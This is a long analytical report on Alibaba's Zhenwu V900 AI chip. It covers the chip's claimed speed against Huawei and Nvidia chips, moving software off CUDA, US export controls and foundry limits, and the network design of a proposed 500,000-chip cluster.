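The first Zhenwu chip, the 810E, offers a rough check on whether the M890's figure counts sparsity. If the M890 is three times as fast as the 810E, the 810E does 100 trillion FP16 operations per second if the figure counts sparsity and 200 trillion if it doesn't. Insiders told TechNode that the 810E matched the H20, which does 148 trillion, and that some upgraded versions beat the A100. TrendForce relayed a report that placed the 810E above the A800, which calculates as fast as the A100. These comparisons fit 200 trillion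 better than 100 trillion, but they are imprecise, and the one with the A800 is also based on memory and bandwidth.

Wu also made the claim after Huawei's figures for the 960DT were public, which would be odd if Alibaba knew its chip was much slower. But 1,800 trillion operations per second in FP16 would be 80% of the B200's speed and nearly twice the H200's, a lot for a Chinese designer to achieve under US export controls. A speed between 900 and 1,800 trillion seems most likely. At that speed, the V900 would be clearly faster than the Ascend 950 but could be faster or slower than the 960DT.

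Huawei's fastest chip for 16-bit arithmetic in 2026 may be an older one, the Ascend 910C. It joins two dies in one package and reaches 780 trillion operations per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. The V900 would comfortably exceed that figure unless both problems apply.

Wu's broader claim is harder to defend because it includes Nvidia's chips. The V900 would need to perform about 1,000 trillion FP16 operations per second to beat the H200, and even the highest estimate of its speed is below the B200's. Whether either Nvidia chip counts as "in China" depends on export rules and on what buyers have obtained.

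### Is the M890 three times as fast as the H20?

According to Mujtaba's headline, Alibaba claims that the M890 has three times the performance of Nvidia's H20. In May, T-Head announced that the M890 had three times the performance of its own previous chip, the 810E, and the headline of Yicai Global's *Alibaba’s T-Head Launches AI Chip With Triple the Computing Performance* refers to that comparison. Mujtaba's article includes both comparisons but attributes only the 810E comparison directly to the company.

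The press claim that the M890 is three times as fast as the H20 does not match the published speeds. At 600 trillion FP16 operations per second, the M890 is about four times as fast as the H20, or about twice as fast if that figure assumes sparsity. The claim probably combines insiders' description of the 810E as comparable to the H20 with T-Head's statement that the M890 is three times as fast as the 810E.

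Any such ratio would also be a poor guide to how fast a chip runs a model. Huawei claimed 2.8 times the H20's performance for the Atlas 350, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator*. The published speeds roughly agree, at 2.9 times the H20's in 16-bit formats and 2.7 times in FP8. But a report relayed by TrendForce put the gain at no more than 60% in multimodal generation, which covers output such as images and video. The most likely reason is that the Atlas 350 has only about a third of the H20's memory bandwidth. The M890's memory bandwidth is unpublished, so its advantage over the H20 could shrink just as much on real work.

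### The chips of 2027

When Wu in September called the V900 "currently" the strongest, it was not yet in production and customers could not buy it. The claim therefore depended on counting announced chips, and among those the V900 had to compete with the 960DT.

The V900 and Huawei's Ascend 960 should reach customers at nearly the same time. According to *首个采用NPO的昇腾960超节点来了！华为新款AI芯片将提前推出* (黄, 2026), Huawei moved the launch of the 960DT up three quarters from the end of 2027, and the launch of the 960PR up one quarter. 李 reported that Huawei would start selling air-cooled Ascend 960 supernodes in the second quarter of 2027 and liquid-cooled ones in the third. Alibaba expects large-scale commercial use of V900 supernodes in the second quarter of 2027.

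Huawei expects its 960PR chip, due in the third quarter, to perform 8,000 trillion FP4 operations per second, more than the highest estimate for the V900. If the claim about the V900 is true at launch, it may therefore hold in FP4 for only about six months. However, the 960PR has a quarter of the 960DT's memory bandwidth, so it is better suited to processing long prompts than to generating answers.

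Huawei plans to release the Ascend 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029, and T-Head plans to release its J900 in 2028. Under an earlier plan, the 970 was to deliver 4,000 trillion operations per second in FP8 and 14.4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*.

Even the highest estimate puts the V900 slightly behind Nvidia's B200, which Nvidia announced in 2024. EvoKernel's early figure for Nvidia's Rubin is more than four times that estimate in FP4.

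Huawei has more deployed supernodes to build on. TechNode reported in *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) that Huawei has deployed more than 1,000 with the Ascend 910C, and that those with the Ascend 950 have entered use. But the 910C also suggests that announced specifications can be unreliable. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Huawei probably meant the 910C to double the performance of the 910B, then reduced its specifications to match that chip, perhaps because of manufacturing problems. That seems inconsistent with the 780 trillion operations per second that Tom's Hardware gives for the 910C, which suggests that even figures for deployed Chinese chips can be uncertain. The 960DT's figures are also targets, though they are at least specific enough for buyers to check later.

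### What analysts made of the claim

Huawei is the competitor that matters most for Wu's claim. According to Zhang, Bernstein Research expected Huawei's share of China's AI chip market to rise from roughly 40% in 2025 to about half in 2026, and Nvidia's to fall from roughly 40% to about 8%.

理財周刊, the Taiwanese magazine that listed the V900's missing figures, rejected the claim as unproven and complained that the company revealing the least was making the most noise. It argued that buyers should compare chips by performance per watt, performance per dollar, and the share of peak speed they reach in practice. The first two comparisons can be made for the Atlas 350 but not yet for the V900. The Atlas 350 draws 600 watts and costs about 111,000 yuan ($16,000), according to Tom's Hardware. It does about 1.3 trillion FP8 operations per second per watt, compared with 0.7 trillion for the H20 and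 4.5 trillion for the B200.

Peddie was milder, arguing that the V900 needs enough speed, memory, bandwidth and software support for thousands of chips to work together efficiently, but does not need to match Nvidia's newest chips on every specification. This is a reasonable test of whether Alibaba can build a good business on the chip, but not of whether the chip is China's fastest.

*Alibaba says its new Zhenwu V900 is China's most powerful AI chip* cites the Associated Press for comments by two Counterpoint Research analysts on China's position more broadly. Neil Shah thought that using more computing power to make up for weaker chips would help China stay strong in its home market. Parv Sharma said that closing the gap would depend on China's chip factories as well as its designers.

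Ma Jihua, a technology analyst whom Zhang interviewed for the state-run Global Times, made the most favourable comments. Ma said the industry had progressed across the board, from chip design to networking and software, but that the most advanced lithography machines and chip-design software were still bottlenecks. Ma did not rank the V900 against other chips, and neither did Peddie, Shah or Sharma.

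### Moving from CUDA

A faster chip is of little use to customers whose software cannot run on it, and most AI software runs on CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its own chips. CUDA includes programming tools, a compiler and large libraries of kernels, which Nvidia has been tuning for nearly two decades. *Alibaba targets Nvidia's dominant software ecosystem with open-source AI stack* (Cao, 2026) reports that most of the world's AI programmers still depend on CUDA, which ties them to Nvidia's hardware.

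The work of switching from CUDA depends on how much of it a customer uses directly. Many developers write their models in PyTorch, a framework that calls Nvidia's libraries. For a standard model, they may only need to install a version of PyTorch for the new chip and change a few lines. Companies that train or run very large models often write their own CUDA kernels for speed, and their engineers have to rewrite and retune these. They also have to test that the model's answers are still as good, because another chip may round numbers differently or add them in another order. Customers who only send questions to Qwen through Alibaba Cloud don't have to do any of this, since Alibaba does it.

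T-Head began releasing SAIL, its counterpart to CUDA, as open source on 18 July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The release covers the driver, compiler, debugger, high-performance libraries and tools for measuring performance, according to 快科技's *平头哥正面硬刚CUDA！真武AI芯片软件栈全面开源* (2026). 理財周刊 reported that SAIL supports PyTorch and vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. Outside engineers can now find faults in the code and adapt it without waiting for T-Head.

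Accounts differ on how much work T-Head says a move to its SAIL software stack would take. 快科技 reported that developers could move existing applications in about seven days without rewriting code. 杨 (2026) wrote in *平头哥开源AI软件栈T-Head SAIL 已全面兼容主流AI生态* that a move would need very few code changes. Cao instead gave seven days as the time needed to adapt SAIL itself to the main AI frameworks. A week is believable for moving a standard PyTorch model, but not for a company that has hundreds of its own CUDA kernels and wants the same efficiency after the move.

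Getting a model to run is also much easier than getting it to run fast. In May, Qwen3.7-Max sped up one of T-Head's kernels tenfold. If many of the others had as much room for improvement, customers would get far less than the chip's peak speed. The result is also somewhat encouraging, because AI models that can write good kernels make leaving CUDA less work.

Huawei opened its equivalent, CANN, in 2025, and publishes more about its use. According to 黄, CANN has more than 5,200 active developers a month, and developers have used it to train over 40 models on Ascend chips. 李 said 61% of developers were from outside Huawei. 黄 also described Ascend with CANN as the only Chinese system that supports pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Alibaba's statement in November that its next Qwen model was training on T-Head chips casts doubt on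 that claim, if the training includes pre-training.

M890 supernodes have run Alibaba's Qwen3.8 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has more than 2 trillion parameters, according to 赵. Kimi K3 is the best evidence for SAIL so far because it shows that SAIL can handle a very large model from outside Alibaba, but 赵 doesn't say how fast the model ran or how much work it took to move it. Customers who adapt their code to the M890 now should be able to reuse much of that work on the V900. T-Head described the V900 as a further development of the M890's architecture in the roadmap that Mujtaba reproduced, so the code should mainly need retuning for the new tensor core.

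## Export controls and who will manufacture the V900

Alibaba has not named the company that will make the V900, and US export controls leave it few candidates. T-Head depends on a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. The two most advanced foundries are TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea. Both use American equipment and software, so the US government claims authority to restrict what they make for Chinese customers. China's leading foundry, SMIC, can work for Alibaba without US permission, but it cannot buy the best chipmaking machines.

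### Which Nvidia chips Chinese companies can buy

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the export controls. It scores a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number. Nvidia's H200 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of about 15,800. It does twice as many 8-bit operations per second, but each number has half as many bits, so the score is the same.

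Until January 2026, BIS presumed it would deny licenses to export such a chip to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have less than 6.5 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Those limits are just above the specifications of AMD's MI325X, which the rule gives as an example alongside Nvidia's H200.

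| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion per second) | BIS score | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Licence for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,800 | 4.8 | case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,900 | 6 | case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8 | presumed refusal |
| Nvidia R200 (early figures) | 7,500 | 120,000 | 13 | presumed refusal |

The rule also requires that the chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and it caps shipments to China at half the number shipped to American customers. The exporter must certify that Chinese orders will not delay American ones or take foundry capacity that American buyers need. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples before export, and the Chinese buyer must control who uses the chips remotely.

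Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Caixin reported that by 20 November the United States had still approved only 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips Chinese companies had applied for, and that many of the approved chips had not shipped. If all 879,000 were H200s, they could do as much 16-bit arithmetic as about 4.3 million of T-Head's Zhenwu 810Es, using the higher estimate of the 810E's speed. T-Head had shipped only 560,000 chips of all kinds by May.

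Beijing has also discouraged purchases. Its guidance bars foreign AI chips from data centres built with state money. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Beijing was less consistent on the H200. In January 2026 Reuters reported that customs officials had told agents the chip was not permitted. About two weeks later, it reported that Beijing had approved a first batch for a few large companies, including Alibaba. Beijing, rather than Washington, may therefore be holding up some of the chips that have not shipped.

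Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in other countries until BIS restricted that on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said it aimed to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipments. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre if they know it will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with computing power above a total score of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Linked data centres count as one. The threshold equals about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 760 H200s would take nearly two years to train a model with Qwen3.8-Max's 95 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens.

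Data centres that were already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access, according to *SemiAnalysis* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of work by the research firm of that name. A Chinese company also can't avoid the licence requirement by owning the foreign data centre. BIS confirmed in June that the requirement depends on where a company is headquartered, wherever it operates, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026).

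### Chips that foreign foundries make for Chinese designers

US export controls apply to TSMC and Samsung through the foreign direct product rule, which treats certain goods made abroad with American technology much like American exports. The controls cover data-centre chips that score 4,800 or more, and some lower-scoring chips that have high computing power for their area. The V900's estimated speed, 450 to 1,800 trillion 16-bit operations per second, gives it a score of 7,200 to 28,800. TSMC or Samsung would therefore need a licence to make it for Alibaba, and BIS's default is to refuse one.

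The exception for the H200 doesn't cover the V900, because it applies only to chips that are already on sale in the United States and are exported from there. Alibaba could get permission to buy an H200 and still be unable to have TSMC make an equally fast V900.

A foundry may not know what a design is for. In 2024, processor dies (the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits) that TSMC had made for another customer turned up in Huawei's AI chips. BIS responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which makes foundries presume that advanced logic chips fall under the strictest controls. The Federal Register (2026) describes three ways to overcome the presumption, involving BIS-approved designers, BIS-approved packaging companies, or designers that meet set criteria. Packaging was the useful route for Chinese designers.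 An approved packager could confirm that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, and the foundry could then deliver it without a licence.

The November rule narrowed this route. It was meant to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies in third countries, according to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다*. Samsung and TSMC told Chinese customers that they would hold back some chips until Washington licensed them, according to a Financial Times report relayed by 박 (2026) in *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*. The Financial Times named Baidu's chip unit Kunlun and ByteDance as Samsung customers. TSMC's pause affects controlled orders on its 16-nanometre process or finer ones. Neither foundry stopped all its shipments to China, and the number of chips involved is unconfirmed.

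The V900 was probably too large for the packaging route even before November. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, has 54 billion transistors and performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which is less than the lowest estimate for the V900.

### From a design to a finished chip

T-Head's engineers describe the chip in code, and design software turns the code into a layout of billions of transistors. In 2025, the US government blocked the leading suppliers of this software, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, from selling it to China for several weeks. T-Head has still produced a series of chips, so design is probably its least constrained step for now. But each layout is designed for one foundry's manufacturing process, so moving it to another foundry means redoing much of the work and can take a year.

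The foundry then uses light to print the layout onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Under American pressure, the Netherlands has never let ASML ship them to China, so SMIC has to use older machines, whose light has a wavelength about 14 times as long. SMIC can still print very fine lines by splitting one pattern across several exposures. But each extra exposure takes machine time and has to line up with the others to within a few nanometres, so SMIC makes fewer wafers per machine and loses more chips to defects.

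SMIC can nevertheless make features small enough to count as 7-nanometre, a generation that TSMC reached in 2018. SMIC had not announced the process, but TechInsights' *SMIC’s Next Generation Process* established this by taking a chip apart. Such an analysis cannot identify the machines SMIC used. TechInsights bought the chip on the open market, according to SemiAnalysis' *China’s SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs*.

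Washington also restricts older equipment when it would go to an advanced Chinese factory. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) widened the list of restricted tools and added high-bandwidth memory. Another rule would extend the US trade blacklist, which includes SMIC, to companies at least half owned by firms on it. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) reported that BIS has suspended that rule until 10 January 2027.

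Memory may be harder to obtain than the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the world's HBM, and the 2024 rule stops them from selling it to China without a licence. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November 2026. Huawei ships chips with its own HBM but has not named the manufacturer. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that CXMT, China's largest maker of working memory, had begun producing small quantities of HBM3E, a recent generation. CXMT's expansion also depends on getting advanced tools, according to *China's CXMT targets 30% DRAM memory market share by 2030* (Shilov, 2026).

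The memory capacities of the Zhenwu chips suggest which memory T-Head needs. HBM comes in stacks of standard sizes, and six stacks of 16, 24 or 36 gigabytes each give exactly the 96, 144 and 216 gigabytes of the 810E, M890 and V900. If T-Head kept to six stacks, the V900 needs 36-gigabyte stacks, which manufacturers build from 12 layers of HBM3E or newer memory. Nine 24-gigabyte stacks would also make 216 gigabytes, but they would take up much more room. Stocks that Chinese companies bought before the 2024 ban could have supplied the 810E's older HBM2e, but they are less likely to supply hundreds of thousands of V900s.

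The last step is packaging, in which a specialist mounts the processor and memory side by side on a base with very fine wiring. Chinese companies can do this, so it is a smaller obstacle than memory. But if each of six memory stacks attaches correctly 99% of the time, about 6% of packages fail, and each failure can waste a working processor and five good stacks.

### What is known of the V900's maker

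According to *Alibaba says its new Zhenwu V900 is China’s most powerful AI chip*, Bloomberg reported in September that it was unclear whether Alibaba works with SMIC, and that SMIC was short of capacity. No later report has named the V900's foundry, manufacturing process or memory supplier. 赵 quotes Wu as expecting T-Head's yearly shipments to rise sharply, without giving a number.

The timing suggests that a Chinese foundry will make the V900. On 19 November, the day the new US rule took effect, Wu still expected the chip to enter mass production in 2027. Wu would have had little reason to expect this if the V900 depended on Samsung or TSMC, unless Alibaba had not yet worked out how the rule affected it. Global Times also reported that Wu spoke of "self-developed domestic computing" and of expanding capacity in 2027 and 2028. Those words fit Chinese manufacture, although a company could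 also call a chip domestic because it had designed it in China. Earlier, in August 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that a Chinese company was making an Alibaba AI chip then in testing, whereas TSMC had made a previous one.

T-Head presumably chose the foundry well before November. On 20 August Wu said that T-Head's second-generation chip would tape out and enter production in the second half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Alibaba expects second-generation T-Head chip to tape out and enter production* (2026). Tape-out is when a designer sends the finished layout to the foundry. Wu probably meant the V900, because the M890 was already running in Alibaba's cloud. The first samples of an advanced chip usually take at least three months to come back. If the V900 taped out in the summer, T-Head had few or no working samples in September, and the threefold performance figure came from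 simulation.

When Alibaba publishes the V900's speed, outsiders will have a clue to the process used to make it. Huawei's Ascend 910C performs 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second with two 7-nanometre dies, so a V900 that performs 900 trillion could plausibly be made with the same process. Reaching 1,800 trillion would need a finer process, more dies or a far better design.

A share listing might reveal the V900's manufacturer sooner. T-Head plans to list in Hong Kong in 2027 and raise $2 billion to $3 billion, according to DoNews's *消息称阿里平头哥计划明年赴港IPO* (2026). Hong Kong prospectuses normally describe a company's largest suppliers, though Chinese chip companies often leave out the names.

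### How many V900s a foundry could make

Foundry output limits how many V900s Alibaba can have. That output depends on how many wafers the foundry sets aside for the chip each month, how many dies fit on a wafer, and what share of those dies work.

A standard wafer is a disc 300 millimetres across, with an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. T-Head has not published the V900's die size, but large AI chips often use dies of about 800 square millimetres, close to the most that a lithography machine can expose at once. Dividing the wafer's area by that die area gives 88, but rectangular dies leave gaps at the edge of the disc, so about 64 whole dies fit.

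Huawei's experience at SMIC is the best guide to the share of chips that will work. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that this share had risen from about 20% to nearly 40% for Huawei's AI chips, and that Huawei was aiming for 60%. The wafer counts below are assumptions because neither Alibaba nor SMIC publishes them. The number of dies in each V900 is also an assumption.

| | Wafers a month | Dies that work | Dies per V900 | V900s a month | Time to make 500,000 |
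|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,000 | 20% | 2 | 6,400 | 6.5 years |
| Middle | 2,000 | 40% | 2 | 25,600 | 20 months |
| High | 4,000 | 60% | 1 | 153,600 | 3 months |

In the middle case, 2,000 wafers hold 128,000 dies, of which 51,200 work, enough for 25,600 chips. That is close to the roughly 30,000 chips a month that T-Head was shipping in the spring. At that rate, a single cluster of 500,000 V900s, the maximum size Alibaba announced, would use up all production until late 2028. The range of estimates is wide, but it shows that Alibaba needs either several thousand wafers a month or a much better yield to fill such a cluster within a year.

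Memory supply could limit V900 production further. With six stacks of 12 layers each, 500,000 V900s would need 36 million memory dies. If 580 dies fit on a wafer and half of them end up in a working stack, the memory would take about 124,000 wafers, compared with 39,000 for the processors in the middle case. CXMT produces HBM3E only in small quantities, far short of that amount.

### Do the controls slow Chinese AI or speed up Chinese chips?

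The best evidence that the controls slow Chinese AI comes from the weeks after the November rule. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, cancelled a $150 million contract to rent Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips in Indonesia, and Tencent expected a delay to its Hunyuan model, according to Radar Digital's *TSMC and Samsung restrict chips to China; Moonshot cancels US$ 150 million* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI reported that SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers had delayed or cancelled since the rule. Some of the lost computing power may be only temporarily unavailable, since cloud companies can still apply for licences.

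But the controls have also given Chinese chip companies customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. The strongest figure supporting this view is Bernstein's forecast that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market would fall to about 8% in 2026. Radar Digital reported that Alibaba was using more of its own chips, and Caixin expected the November rule to hurt China's model developers but help its chip designers, foundries and toolmakers. In *China's chip push gains momentum*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Ma Tong (2026) pointed to faster progress as well as higher sales. Huawei had brought its Ascend 960DT forward by three quarters, and CXMT had started mass production on its fifth-generation memory platform.

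The argument about progress is weaker than the one about sales. SMIC's 7-nanometre chips became public in July 2022, three months before Washington introduced broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools. SemiAnalysis attributed SMIC's rise to state subsidies, engineers hired from TSMC and its own expertise. Earlier American restrictions had given China a reason to spend on chipmaking, but Beijing had been subsidising the industry for years before them. Beijing's guidance against foreign chips also accounts for part of Nvidia's decline.

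Many foreign chips have reached China despite the export controls. SemiAnalysis estimated that they included more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, according to AIAIAI.FYI. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of servers and cooling, that would be about a million chips. Supporters of looser controls sometimes cite the quality of Chinese models as proof that the controls don't work, but that quality may be partly due to weak enforcement. Alibaba's training of its next Qwen model on T-Head chips is a better test of what Chinese laboratories can do with domestic chips alone.

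China's foundries limit how far the country can make up for weaker chips with more computing power. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research thought that approach would help China, while Shah's colleague Parv Sharma pointed to the foundry limit. Replacing one good chip with three weaker ones can also take much more memory and electricity. China has plenty of electricity, but until CXMT or another Chinese company makes HBM in volume, the controls will probably deprive Chinese AI developers of more computing power than domestic chipmakers can replace.

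## The 500,000-chip cluster

In September Alibaba unveiled a server that "can support a supernode cluster comprising up to 500,000 cards", according to Media OutReach Newswire. (A card is a chip on its own circuit board.) *Alibaba says its new Zhenwu V900 is China’s most powerful AI chip* reports that Eddie Wu said a single cluster could hold that many and would train and run frontier models. Wu did not say where Alibaba would build its new data centres. In November he gave the second quarter of 2027 as the date for large-scale use of V900 clusters, but did not give their size. Alibaba has not announced a site, opening date or customer for a cluster of 500,000 V900s.

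The figure is therefore a design limit. IT168's *加快云上超节点算力规模化供给，阿里云超节点Q4将开新服* (2026) reports that Wu Jiesheng, who runs Alibaba Cloud's elastic computing business, listed it among the features of an upcoming server generation. He also listed a network carrying 200 petabits (200 million gigabits) per second with a delay of 6 microseconds.

Alibaba's largest Zhenwu clusters with a known location use the M890. The first opened in August in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, and the second in December in Zhongwei, Ningxia, where a single cluster can have up to 100,000 chips, according to 快科技. IT168 described the M890 service as already being a 100,000-card cluster, but Alibaba has not said how many chips either site contains. A full V900 cluster would need 500,000 chips, nearly as many as the 560,000 that T-Head had shipped across all generations by May.

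### From the chip to the supernode

Inside a supernode, the chips exchange data through T-Head's own switch chip, the ICN Switch. The first version carries 25.6 terabits (3.2 terabytes) per second, and data takes less than 150 nanoseconds to travel between AI chips, according to Mujtaba. Switches of this type connect 64 M890s at their full 800 gigabytes per second each, a total of 51.2 terabytes per second. That is 16 times what one switch can carry, if T-Head counts both figures the same way. If each chip had a link of 50 gigabytes per second to each of 16 switches, 64 chips would use the full capacity of every switch, which would explain why the full-speed group stops at 64.

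The switch also lets one chip read another's memory by address, much as it reads its own. Without this feature, the software has to pack the data into a message and the receiver has to unpack it, which takes far longer than 150 nanoseconds.

A group of 64 M890s has 9,216 gigabytes of memory. Alibaba designed it to run mixture-of-experts models of up to 10 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *Alibaba Cloud makes its M890 AI supernode available in China* (2026). A 10-trillion-parameter model would not fit at one byte per parameter, since it would need 10,000 gigabytes. In MXFP4 it takes up about 5,300 gigabytes, which leaves about 3,900 for the stored records of users' text.

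Alibaba gave the internal bandwidth of the Panjiu AL128, its 128-chip server from May, in petabytes per second, which is far more than the chips' links add up to. The English version probably confused bits with bytes, because *聚焦WAIC｜平头哥真武芯片与阿里云磐久超节点服务器入选2026 WAIC“镇馆之宝”* (徐, 2026) gives the figure in petabits, and the links total 0.8 petabits per second. The switch connects only 64 chips at full speed, so the AL128 presumably contains two such groups or has a slower connection between its halves. Cloud customers rent 64 chips at a time.

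T-Head promises full-speed connections among about a thousand V900 chips, 赵 reported. The server for this is probably the Panjiu AL64, which Alibaba Cloud showed the same day as the chip. Each AL64 holds 64 chips, and 16 servers can form a supernode of 1,024 chips, according to 看点时报's *全球首发SNPO光互连超节点服务器亮相云栖大会* (2026). The design accepts Zhenwu and other companies' chips. Its size and optical links match Wu Jiesheng's description of the coming generation.

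A thousand chips do not fit in one rack, and copper wires carry the fast signals between them well for only about a metre. Over longer distances, the signals have to travel as light. In most data centres, a pluggable module at the edge of the circuit board converts the signal, and sending the electrical signal that far uses a lot of power. Near-package optics puts the converter beside the chip. Huawei uses 5,500 such converters in its Ascend 960 supernode in place of 48,000 ordinary modules and saves more than 550 kilowatts, according to 杨 (2026), in *华为在2026全联接大会发布昇腾960超节点，采用NPO技术*. That is about 134 watts for each of the supernode's 4,096 chips. Huawei presented this as the world's first supernode with near-package optics. Five days later, Alibaba presented the AL64 as the world's first with SNPO, its own variety of the same technology.

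A supernode of 1,024 V900s would have 221 terabytes of memory and a combined chip bandwidth of 1.2 petabytes (not petabits) per second.

### The network between supernodes

A full cluster would contain about 490 of these supernodes. Data leaves a supernode through a network card, which splits it into packets and sends them. The card also writes incoming data directly to memory, bypassing the server's main processor. T-Head's Panmai 920 card carries 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second and was already in mass production in April, according to GMT8 Press' *Ali Pingtou Brother released the first smart network card Panmai 920* (2026). ("Pingtou Brother" is a literal translation of T-Head's Chinese name.) The M890 supernodes in Zhongwei use this card. The V900 server also has a Panmai card, but Alibaba has not said which model.

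The third T-Head component in the V900 server, after the switch and the network card, is the Zhenyue controller, which manages the flash drives. The drives store the training text and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training so that a run can resume from them.

The newest network Alibaba has described in detail is HPN 8.0 Pro. One cluster can have more than 130,000 ports of 800 gigabits per second, for a total of 104 petabits per second. Divided among 500,000 chips, that would give each chip 208 gigabits, or 26 gigabytes, per second. A V900 would exchange data with other chips in its supernode at 1,200 gigabytes per second, 46 times as fast.

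Alibaba has not said that the V900 cluster will use HPN 8.0 Pro. Zhao attributes the 500,000-chip scale to a "newly designed" network, and the 200 petabits per second that Wu Jiesheng cited is about twice what HPN 8.0 Pro can carry. Wu's figure works out to 400 gigabits per second per chip, the speed of one Panmai 920.

Both networks look like versions of a standard two-layer design. Each switch in the lower layer uses half its ports for chips and the other half for the upper layer, and each upper switch has one link to every lower switch. If every switch has *k* ports, the network can have *k* lower switches with *k*/2 chips each, for a total of up to *k*²/2 chips. NVIDIA makes a switch that carries 102.4 terabits per second. Under this formula, dividing its capacity into 512 ports of 200 gigabits per second gives 131,072 connections, while 1,024 ports of 100 gigabits give 524,288.

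If the operator builds four such networks side by side and attaches every network card to all four, the first version provides 131,072 connections of 800 gigabits per second, which matches HPN 8.0 Pro. The second provides 524,288 connections of 400 gigabits per second, or a total of 210 petabits per second, which matches the 500,000-chip cluster. Alibaba has not published its layout, but Huawei uses two layers and four parallel networks for its own limit of 512,000 Ascend 960 chips, as 杨 reported. The 500,000 figure is therefore more likely to come from the number of ports on the largest available switches than from the number of chips Alibaba expects to install.

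Alibaba says HPN 8.0 Pro cuts the impact of network failures and upgrades from 50% to 25%. Four parallel networks would also explain this drop, because a server with four connections loses a quarter of its bandwidth when one fails, compared with half for a server with two.

The 6-microsecond delay limits how far apart the cluster's chips could be. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre through glass fibre, so even if the switches added no delay, the fibre between two chips could be at most 1.2 kilometres long. Wu Jiesheng also spoke of moving towards "wide-area" supernodes. Ulanqab and Zhongwei are nearly 800 kilometres apart, and a signal would take about 4 milliseconds to travel between them, more than 600 times the cluster's delay.

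### How training uses the network

Training needs all the chips at once, but inference barely needs the network between supernodes. A copy of the model that fits in one supernode can serve users without communicating with the other copies, so for inference a cluster of 500,000 chips works as 490 or more separate machines on the same site.

Engineers split a training run among chips in several ways. Within a supernode, they divide the model's large parameter tables among the chips, which each multiply their own part and then combine the results. In a mixture-of-experts model, they also place the experts on different chips and send each token to the experts selected for it. These exchanges happen at every layer, and the chips can do little until they finish, so the exchanges should use the fastest links. Each supernode holds a complete copy of the model, and each copy trains on different text.

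Each copy processes different text, so its backward pass produces a different gradient, the set of numbers that determines how to adjust the parameters. After every batch, the chips average the gradients across all the copies, and every copy then makes the same adjustment. Without this step, the copies would become 490 different models, each trained on a small part of the text.

If each copy of Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, is spread across 1,000 chips, each chip holds 2.4 billion parameters. Their gradients take up 4.8 gigabytes at two bytes each. With the usual method of averaging gradients, each chip sends about twice that amount, or 9.6 gigabytes, which takes 0.37 seconds at 26 gigabytes per second.

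Adding chips shortens the calculation but not the averaging. The table assumes batches of 100 million tokens and V900s that each have a peak speed of 900 trillion 16-bit operations per second and achieve 40% of it in practice.

| Number of V900s | Calculation per batch | Averaging at 26 GB/s per chip | Averaging at 50 GB/s per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 32 seconds | 0.30 seconds | 0.15 seconds |
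| 50,000 | 3.2 seconds | 0.36 seconds | 0.19 seconds |
| 500,000 | 0.32 seconds | 0.37 seconds | 0.19 seconds |

The averaging hardly matters with 5,000 chips, but with 500,000 chips and the bandwidth of HPN 8.0 Pro, it takes longer than the calculation. This may be why Alibaba wants a network with twice the capacity. The chips can reduce the delay by averaging some gradients while they are still calculating others. Bigger batches also help, but beyond a certain size, extra text in a batch improves the model less and less. A faster V900 would make the imbalance worse, because the averaging would take as long as before. At 1,800 trillion operations per second, the calculation would take 0.16 seconds.

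### How often a cluster of this size would fail

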